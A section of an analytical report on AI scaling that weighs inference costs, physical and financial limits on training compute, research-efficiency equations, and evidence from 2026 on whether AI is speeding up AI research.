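### Do the last tasks cost the most to run?

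*GATE* assumes that the hardest tasks to automate also take the most compute to run. Erdil argues for this from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for computers, and vice versa. Evolution never optimised brains for arithmetic or chess, so machines easily beat them at both, but machines have much less room to be more efficient than brains at moving about and handling everyday situations.

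The advantage has shrunk in that order so far. By Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. They are less than ten times faster at searching the web and writing a report, as OpenAI's Deep Research does. If the pattern continues, the last tasks to be automated will take AI at least as much compute as they take a brain.

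In tests from 2024 and 2025, AI agents were much cheaper than people, though they may have used nearly as much computation. On METR's software tasks, more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than 10% of what an engineer would have charged. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, an eight-hour run cost about $123, while the human experts cost about $1,855. These savings don't contradict Erdil's claim, which is about compute, because they come from chips costing much less per hour than engineers. Milkweed converts the METR figures into chip time and finds that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100. That averages 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the hour, half of Carlsmith's figure for a brain.

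The conversion is rough. It starts from list prices, which include the seller's profit, so the true chip time is probably shorter. It also covers only tasks that models could already solve, which likely need less compute than the rest.

AI can be very expensive when it first manages a new task. OpenAI's o3, in its most expensive mode, used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 visual puzzles, at $2,000 to $3,000 per puzzle, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Within a decade, it's conceivable that 60-80% of all jobs could be*. People usually solve such puzzles in minutes. The cheaper mode used less than a hundredth as many tokens.

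OpenAI's internal figures from 2026 fit the same pattern. Its median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day, about twice the cost of eight hours of the engineer in the METR comparison. The investor Tunguz calculates from OpenAI's data that 40 times as much spending on compute bought only three times as many hours of work, so each hour cost 13 times as much. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also still needed a person to step in. Some of the spending is probably waste, because researchers who don't pay for their agents have little reason to be frugal.

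Revenue per chip is another check. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent in the world, roughly what the average person produces. Erdil noted that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, and he expected it to stay flat or fall. Li and Bye's growth rate implies that the leading developers were earning about $75 billion a year in May 2026, or less than $4,000 for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents. That is too low because it leaves out other companies' revenue and counts chips that the leading developers don't use. Even so, it shows no sign that more capable models bring in much more revenue per chip.

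The best argument against Erdil is that inference prices fall quickly once AI can do a task. The price of GPT-4-level inference fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in under two years. Milkweed estimated in 2025 that the world had enough chips to replace about 1% of knowledge workers, even if AI could do all their work. Running the agents around the clock would raise this to about 3%. If inference keeps getting ten times cheaper each year, the 1% share would grow to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

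This projection could be wrong because the price declines apply to work that an older or smaller model can do. Work that AI has only just learned to do goes to the newest and most expensive models, and there would always be some such work during a transition to full automation. Li and Bye estimate that at the end of 2027, cheap models could supply far more hours of work than the world's billion knowledge workers do, but the most capable models could supply only 14% to 70% as many hours as those workers.

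The premium may not last long. If prices fell ninefold a year, the slowest decline that Epoch AI has measured, the 275-fold gap between the stock of chips in May 2026 and *GATE*'s requirement for all tasks would close in about two and a half years, even if nobody built another chip. But Epoch AI measured those declines on language tasks, where developers can train a small model to copy a large one. No comparable record of prices exists for physical work, which *GATE* counts among its tasks and which Moravec's paradox concerns most.

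## How much further can spending and chip production raise compute?

The threshold for half of past scaling, 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, is 4.7 OOMs above GPT-6 Astra's training run. Reaching it requires making, powering and paying for enough chips. Estimates of the physical limits suggest developers could cover about half of those OOMs by 2030. How long the rest takes depends mainly on whether spending on AI keeps growing.

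### Physical limits in 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade. It assumes that runs last two to nine months and that a single company can use 10% to 40% of the available chips or power.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Top of the range against the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
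| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 150 times too small |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 23 times too small |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 9 times too small |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 4 times larger |
| Delays between chips | — | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2 times larger |

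Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, and that power would limit developers first, followed by chips. Such a run would be as large a jump in compute over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, but only 2.3 orders of magnitude above Astra.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The same calculation for the threshold gives about 1,400 gigawatts, more than all the power plants in the United States can produce (about 1,200). If developers waited until 2036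 and chips kept getting 28% more efficient each year, a run at the threshold would need about 310 gigawatts, still two thirds of average American generation in 2023.

Supplying that much power would be affordable, since Epoch AI expected power to add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Connecting it to the grid would be harder. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, but a transmission line typically takes about ten, and new power stations in the United States wait five years on average for a connection. Epoch AI thought going far beyond 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

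Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, devotes all of its most advanced production to AI until 2030. A single training run could then use at most 2 × 10^31 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

Data is the most uncertain of the four limits. The top of the range assumes that the internet holds 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, that this doubles by 2030, that 80% is discarded as low quality, and that the model trains on the rest ten times. A run at the threshold needs 12 quadrillion tokens, which would be available only near the top of the range. Models could also write their own training text. Epoch AI estimates that producing text of high enough quality would take about as much compute as training on it, which would add 0.3 OOMs to the compute required, but nobody had shown that this works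 for pretraining at the largest scale.

The last limit is that training updates have to happen one after another. Each batch of text passes through every layer of the network, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at each layer, which takes a minimum time however many chips there are. If only chips in the same server had to exchange results, a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could use up to 6 × 10^31 FLOP, just above the threshold. With thousands of chips in many servers working on each layer, the limit falls to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. It would rise roughly tenfold if bigger models can learn from bigger batches, which is plausible but speculative. A run at the threshold would therefore probably need new network designs as well as more chips.

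### The forecast in late 2026

Epoch AI's forecast has held up well so far. It assumed that runs would grow 4-fold a year from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, which gives 9 × 10^26 by September 2026, close to Astra's 10^27. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, the largest run now has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If it instead keeps doubling every 14 months, as it did between Grok 4 and Astra, it will reach only about 10^28.

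Chip production has also been in line with the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an October 2026 finding by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, which together imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The computing power sold had grown faster in 2023, by about 6-fold. There are hints that growth has slowed further since, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

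The largest data centres are growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and mid-2026, though data errors mean the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. In June 2026, Epoch expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no site to be much larger until late 2027. Meta's Hyperion, projected to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, could train a model with about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. If the record then keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a single site could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a 300-day run by about mid-2029.

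A run at the threshold would need 3,500 Hyperions for 100 days. It's also unclear whether the 2030 run would be enough for much automation. When the forecast came out, Besiroglu, a co-author, told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 might not produce an AI you could hire like a remote worker.

### Three or four OOMs

On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu estimated that there were "maybe three or four orders of magnitude of scaling left" before building data centres, power plants and chip factories would take a sizeable share of world output. By his count, compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, so the remaining scaling was only 30% to 44% of past scaling. By this estimate, an economy of roughly today's size could not match half of past scaling.

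Besiroglu expected scaling to become a burden on the world economy three or four orders of magnitude (OOMs) above Grok 3, the largest known run at the time. That is 3.5 × 10^29 to 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Astra has since used almost half an OOM of that room, which leaves about 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs. The threshold is 13 to 130 times larger than the compute level at which Besiroglu expected the burden to begin.

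He gave this as a rough figure in conversation, based on extrapolations of energy and chip production. It isn't a hard limit, because countries could spend a sizeable share of their output on AI, as they have on wars, and they would have good reason to if AI were already doing a large share of the work.

Some of the remaining OOMs don't require new chips. Astra's chips were equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, about 1% of the world's stock in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best-supplied company could put about 26% of the world's AI chips into one run. At that share, the May 2026 stock could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. That is 1.7 OOMs above Astra, but developers can make this gain only once. The other three OOMs need about 900 times as much computing power as the world had in May 2026.

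No developer is close to a 26% share yet. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, including those for research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4-fold a year, while the world's total has grown 3-fold. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and these growth rates continued for both of them and the world, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

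### When spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates what happens to training compute if investors stop paying more each year. It starts from three training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. From the first system to the third, computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

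Most of this growth comes from spending. The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, and Nesov estimated the cost of the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising at that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks can't happen unless AI has become far more useful by then. When spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculated that training systems would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

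Compute would take nine years to grow by five orders of magnitude (OOMs) at 3.55-fold a year, or 34 years at 1.4-fold. On Nesov's assumptions, compute most likely grows at the faster rate until 2028, when the largest system can train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and at the slower rate after spending levels off. The threshold is then another three OOMs away, which would take 20 years at 1.4-fold a year, so developers would reach it in about 2048.

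One of the two main objections in the forum discussion under the post was that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse if demand stopped growing, so a dollar would buy more chips. A commenter estimated that this could save 30% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving is a one-time gain that saves less than three years out of 22.

The other objection came from a commenter who counted chips instead of dollars. The commenter multiplied the computing power of each square millimetre of chip, the area produced each year and the share that goes into the largest run, and found growth of about 3.4-fold a year for the next three years, which matches Nesov's figure. In the long run, though, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold a year combined, which would make Nesov's rate of 1.4 too slow. A company that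 raised its spending by 10% a year while chips got 1.4 times cheaper each year would have almost the same growth, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 instead of 2050.

| What still grows | Growth per year | Years for 4.7 OOMs | Years for 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and performance per dollar | 3.55-fold | 8.5 | 9 |
| Chip production and chip quality | 1.56-fold | 24 | 26 |
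| Performance per dollar, at the rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 27 | 29 |
| Performance per dollar, at Nesov's rate | 1.4-fold | 32 | 34 |

The 1.49 comes from Epoch AI's data on the chips sold each quarter from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. It is an average over uneven progress, since performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one such jump are a weak basis for a 30-year forecast.

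Nesov also expected text to run out sooner than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies. Many developers now use "mixture of experts" models, which run only a small part of the network for each token. These models need less compute for the same performance but far more text, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run at the threshold would need about 43 quadrillion tokens, twice Epoch AI's highest estimate of the supply in 2030.

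So far, the buildout has roughly kept to Nesov's schedule. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would reach a million H100-equivalents in November, the size Nesov expected. But a later commenter in another forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects training systems of only 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with 5 if the trend since 2022 had continued. The commenter expects 5-gigawatt systems between 2029 and 2031, and growth after that at close to the rate that performance per dollar improves.

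### Factories, memory and the price of compute

In 2025, AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, according to the commenter who counted chips. Chipmakers could increase the supply of AI chips quickly by taking production away from phones and laptops, but there is less and less of that production left to take. A 2026 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site breaks the roughly 3-fold annual growth in the leading developers' compute into 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories and 1.8-fold from AI's rising share of advanced production. AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, which leaves little room for further growth in that share.

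Without the 1.8, growth falls to about 1.7-fold a year, and 4.7 OOMs take 21 years. This growth rate is close to the forum commenter's 1.56, and both are far below today's. According to the post, a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips will limit new factories until at least 2030. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. But from 2014 to 2023, TSMC raised its capital spending by 15% a year and produced only 8% more wafers a year, the silicon discs that it cuts into chips. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast estimated from this that even increasing spending by 50% every year would raise output by only about 27% a year.

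Memory is also scarce. Epoch AI found in 2024 that makers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold nearly all of their output until 2026. Much of the growth in that output came from converting lines that made ordinary memory, which may have contributed to a shortage of that too. The price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the developer Alderson in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* Alderson expects shortages to get worse through 2027 and ease in 2028, when new factories open.

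The price of using chips has also started to rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast post, short-term rental prices for chips have risen more than 40% since February 2026, and Google was paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the short-term price.

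A 40% rise in rental prices cancels a year of improvement in performance per dollar at Nesov's rate, which affects every projection based on that measure. Prices could stay high because a chip earns more when it runs a better model. The post estimates that an H100 able to do a software engineer's job would rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. High prices also encourage chipmakers to build more factories, but those take years to open, and in the meantime a developer with a fixed budget can afford less compute.

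### Where the money would come from

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, almost 1% of world output. Stewart reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected in June that these companies would spend more than the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend on borrowing or new investors. A study of Anthropic on the same page concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

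The largest companies can't keep growing their compute 4-fold a year for long without changing the whole economy. If the leading developers can no longer take over other people's chips, and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, their spending has to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep that pace. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $52 trillion in 2031, half of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. The orders of magnitude of compute needed for full automation may therefore be affordable only after partial automation has made the world much richer.

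Erdil used spending to estimate when that might happen. Wages for jobs that people can do from home come to about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he put the world total at roughly $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion seven or eight years after April 2025. But since early 2023, each quarter had added a roughly constant $20 billion to annualized revenue. At that pace, it would take about 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. He preferred a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This puts full automation of remote work decades away.

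Spending since then has been closer to the fast path. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and planned similar growth for 2026. If total investment in AI kept growing at that rate, it would rise from $1 trillion to $20 trillion in less than six years.

The comparison with wages is loose. If AI workers cost much less than the people they replace, AI could do all remote work long before Nvidia earned $20 trillion. Revenue could also reach that level without full automation, if AI created new kinds of work or chips became much more expensive. Still, the extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much compute the money would buy. That revenue would be 200 times the roughly $100 billion of AI chips Nvidia sold in 2024. If compute per dollar also grew by a factor of 1.49 each year for eight years, the compute sold each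 year would rise by 3.7 OOMs. Developers would still need to put a larger share of the world's chips into a single run to cover the remaining OOM.

Erdil expects a slowdown because of what happened to the internet industry. Its worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, growth slowed tenfold, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. If AI spending slowed in the same way, it would grow 4-fold in 25 years, adding 0.6 OOMs of compute. Cheaper chips, at Nesov's rate, would add another 3.7 OOMs, for a total of 4.3 by about 2050, slightly less than half of past scaling.

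The dotcom comparison may be too pessimistic, because websites couldn't replace most office workers and AI might. Erdil agrees that AI's growth will eventually avoid the fate of the dotcom boom, but he expects this to happen only after AI has automated much of the economy. He gave a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years.

Erdil expects a budget of $10 trillion a year to buy 10^26 FLOP/s in 2045. A nine-month run at the threshold, using 26% of the world's chips at 40% of their peak speed, would require a world total of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, $10 trillion a year would buy that much in about 2040, and $1 trillion a year, roughly the current level of investment, would buy it in about 2047.

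## How far can research on chips and algorithms close the gap?

If developers rely only on more spending and chip production, they may not reach the threshold for half of past scaling until the 2040s. Research could bring that date forward, since chips and algorithms have both improved for more than a decade. But research effort grew over the same years, so the trends don't show how fast progress would be if research budgets levelled off or if AI did the research instead of people.

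### The research equation

*GATE* describes research with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × spending^λ ÷ efficiency^φ

Efficiency means FLOP per dollar for chips and effective FLOP per physical FLOP for software. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress, and it is below 1, so doubling the budget less than doubles the pace, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ sets how much harder further gains become once researchers have found the easy ones. The constant θ makes the equation match the pace at the start of 2025, when software efficiency was doubling about once a year and chip efficiency was growing about 30% a year.

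By default, λ is 0.14 for both software and chips, while φ is 0.32 for software and 0.0769 for chips. If software becomes ten times more efficient, progress on an unchanged budget slows by a factor of 10^0.32, or about 2.1. To restore the old pace, spending^0.14 has to rise by the same factor, which takes about 190 times as much money. For chips, a tenfold gain slows progress by a factor of only 1.2, and 3.5 times the budget makes up for it.

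The model starts with annual research spending of $5 billion on software and $100 billion on chips. Keeping software on its 2025 pace through one tenfold gain would raise the software research budget to about $1 trillion a year. A second tenfold gain would raise it to about $190 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. Two tenfold gains in chips would raise the chip research budget to only about $1.3 trillion.

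The table shows how long each gain takes if research budgets stay flat instead. These times include the slowdown in the model as efficiency nears its physical limits.

| Gain in efficiency | Software at the 2025 pace | Software with a flat budget | Chips at the 2025 pace | Chips with a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 100-fold | 7 years | 23 years | 17 years | 26 years |
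| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 84 years | 25 years | 53 years |

With a flat budget, software progress nearly stops after two OOMs, but some forecasts simply extend the trend. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year if investment in computing hardware stopped growing. At fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Most of that decline comes from algorithms improving threefold a year, and under the research equation that pace would continue only if research effort kept growing rapidly.

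### What the exponents rest on

*GATE* takes its value of λ from the chess program Stockfish, which has by far the best data. Erdil and co-authors found in 2024 that Stockfish's rate of improvement is proportional to research labour raised to the power of about 0.4, so doubling the labour makes progress about 30% faster. *GATE* then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, because it assumes that a budget ten times larger buys only 2.2 times as much research labour. The 0.35 matters about as much as the 0.4, but the explanation of the setting gives no measurement to support it. *GATE* also applies the chess figure to chips.

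φ comes from the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. For software, the 2024 study found returns of about 1.25 across several fields, including computer vision and chess, which gives 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32. For chips, Davidson used data on graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022 to estimate returns of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The central estimate gives 0.4 ÷ 5.2 = 0.0769.

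The estimates of how hard research will get over the next several orders of magnitude are based on data from a chess engine, some image classifiers and 16 years of graphics processors. Epoch AI says φ could be off by about an order of magnitude in either direction. Across its range for software, 0.1 to 1, the research budget increase needed to keep progress steady through a tenfold gain runs from 5-fold to 14-million-fold.

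The software equation fits past progress poorly. If software efficiency doubled every year from 2015 to 2025, the equation implies that spending grew about 7.6-million-fold to sustain that pace. Given spending of $5 billion in 2025, the world would have spent less than $700 on software research in 2015. Even if efficiency doubled only every 16 months, the 2015 figure would be about $34,000. Either something other than this spending must have driven much of the progress, or research must raise efficiency far more than the exponents imply. The obvious candidate for another driver is growth in compute for experiments. The $5 billion covers only salaries, for about 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and OpenAI alone was due to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025.

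The paper's text and tables also disagree on three settings. The text gives a λ of 0.14 for software, a starting budget of $10 billion and a ceiling of five OOMs on software gains, while the tables give 0.0625, $5 billion and four OOMs. The 0.0625 is probably a misprint, because it lies outside the range printed next to it. The paper's value for θ can also be reproduced only with a λ of 0.14 and a budget of $5 billion. No similar check shows which ceiling is correct. Epoch AI planned regular updates to the online version of the model, so its current settings may differ from those in both the text and the tables.

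### How much room is left?

*GATE* sets limits on how far research can go. For chips, the limit is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, five OOMs above the 10^18 that an H100 delivers. The calculation starts from an estimate that ordinary silicon chips could perform at most about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, using low-precision 4-bit numbers. If electricity became ten times cheaper, at one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 FLOP. Spread over ten years of use, that gives 10^23 FLOP per year.

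But the H100 figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which takes about 16 times as much energy per operation as 4-bit arithmetic. The paper gives a 16-bit limit of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule but doesn't use it. Using it lowers the ceiling to about 10^22, or four OOMs above the H100. Half of past scaling is 4.7 OOMs, so in that case better chips alone could never supply it unless developers learned to train models in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI allows for an error of two OOMs either way.

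The software ceiling of four OOMs is even more speculative. One argument for it uses a theorem about the smallest network that can smoothly fit a set of data. Applied to ImageNet, the theorem suggests that 10^11 FLOP might be enough to train a good image classifier, ten OOMs less than the best one took. But this calculation treats ImageNet's 1,000 categories as its data points. ImageNet has more than a million labelled images, and using those raises the minimum to about 10^17 FLOP, between four and five OOMs less than the best classifier took.

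Another argument compares the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in 30 years with Davidson's requirement of 10^36 for training AGI, which suggests 12 OOMs of room for improvement if 10^36 is right. The last argument is a rule of thumb based on past progress. Algorithms gained about four OOMs in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another four are more likely than not. The default matches this rule, with a range from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

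Progress slows well before it reaches either ceiling, because the model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of OOMs that remain. When software has gained two of its four OOMs, it improves half as fast as the equation would otherwise predict. Even if chip budgets rose enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, the ceiling would slow chip progress so much that the first 2.5 OOMs took 29 years.

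If chips and software both reach their ceilings, together they contribute nine OOMs. The default requirement for automating everything, 10^36.5 effective FLOP, is 10.8 OOMs above the largest run at the start of 2025, so higher spending or extra inference compute would have to supply the remaining 1.8. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, they have already used about 0.9 of the four OOMs available from software.

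The four OOMs would run out even sooner under a wider definition of software progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also count the gains developers get from a finished base model through better prompting, tools and further training. They cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that these gains are worth another factor of three each year. Software would then improve about ninefold a year and use up the four OOMs in just over four years. Either progress will soon slow sharply or the four-OOM ceiling is too low for gains of this kind.

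### Putting AI to work on AI

The 0.35 in the research equation reflects how hard it is to turn money into good researchers. If AI can do the research, a developer can buy chips to run more copies of it, and research labour might grow in proportion to spending. Keeping software progress steady through a tenfold gain would then take 6.3 times the budget instead of 190 times.

Better software also lets the same chips run more copies of an AI system, which can then improve the software further. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, that this loop could produce accelerating progress even if nobody built another chip. They expect that shortly after AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers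 than there are leading human researchers.

Progress then accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1. With returns of exactly 1, doubling software efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, which provides the effort needed for the next doubling, so progress continues at a constant pace. If returns are above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and conclude that returns are probably above 1.

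At the value of 1.25 found for software in general, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the one before. The size of the new workforce matters much more. If AI supplied 1,000 times today's research effort, software progress would immediately become 16 times faster, given an exponent of 0.4. With the other settings at their defaults, including the four-OOM ceiling, software would then improve 100-fold in less than six months, compared with 23 years on a flat human budget. These estimates assume that thinking is the only input research needs.

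Erdil disputes that assumption. Researchers also need compute for experiments and data to learn from, and he expects these to become the limit if thinking alone grows by many OOMs. The formula he and Besiroglu use for bottlenecks in the whole economy illustrates the size of the effect. If experiments are half of the work and extra thinkers can't speed them up, then with the formula's ρ at −1, unlimited thinking raises research output at most fourfold. With an exponent of 0.4, that makes progress 1.7 times faster, instead of 16 times.

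It is hard to tell from past data which of these views is right, because compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If the added compute caused much of the progress, the returns to researchers alone are lower than they look and could be below 1.

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of models could take months. They argue that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both. A method that needs a tenth of the compute allows ten times as many experiments, or cuts a 100-day training run to ten days. But if developers use the gain to shorten the run, the new model gets no more effective compute than the old one.

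Erdil's other objection would undermine this answer. He thinks most important innovations in AI software work only at large scale. If so, a developer has to test them in large runs, and reducing the compute that small experiments need doesn't help. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, which fits his view. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed set of chips could try only a handful of ideas at the scale where they matter.

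Erdil also doubts that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than remote work in general, because real research is messier than writing code and interpreting results. If he is right, AI that could start the loop would already be close to full automation, so the loop would not bring it much sooner.

He describes these arguments as not very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the ten years from April 2025, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He would raise that to about 50% if his arguments failed, which implies roughly a 20% chance that they fail. He finds a speedup more plausible after AI has automated much of the economy, because that would expand compute and data as well as thinking.

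MacAskill and Moorhouse make an argument that depends less on the returns to research. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once the two are similar in size, they expect total research effort to grow far faster than it ever has. This is a good reason to expect a jump in cognitive labour, but it doesn't resolve the objection about experiments. They expect progress to speed up less in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. If Erdil is right, AI is another such field.

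Genewein and colleagues accept that AI improving AI could in principle make growth rates rise without limit, but note that in finite systems something usually slows growth long before that, so growth follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

### What happened in 2026

Google gave two seemingly contradictory accounts of its progress in late 2026. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors were driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited this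 for the faster pace of releases, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives more detail on the October finding. It reports that Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Agents handled 11.9% of proposed code changes from start to finish in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to work on the rest. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

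The November statement is vaguer. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to present the effect favourably. But he spoke after the release of Neon, a newer model than the one in the October report, and the two accounts don't strictly conflict. Under the research equation, software progress slows unless research effort keeps rising, so AI could do a growing share of the work while the index only stays on its old trend.

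If the equation's exponent on research effort is 0.4, speeding up progress by 30%, as seen on Google's index after April, would take about twice the effort. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured on Anthropic's models would take about five times as much. These conversions are loose because the indexes measure ability rather than efficiency.

A large speedup in one part of AI training can have a small effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one piece of the code that trains Gemini 23% faster. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this cut total training time by about 1%, presumably because that piece accounts for only about a twentieth of the run. The same article describes Dream-RSI, a Google DeepMind project in which agents use records of their past searches to build simulators,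 then try out thousands of search strategies without repeating the expensive experiments. If this works broadly, it would be the kind of workaround Eth and Davidson have in mind.

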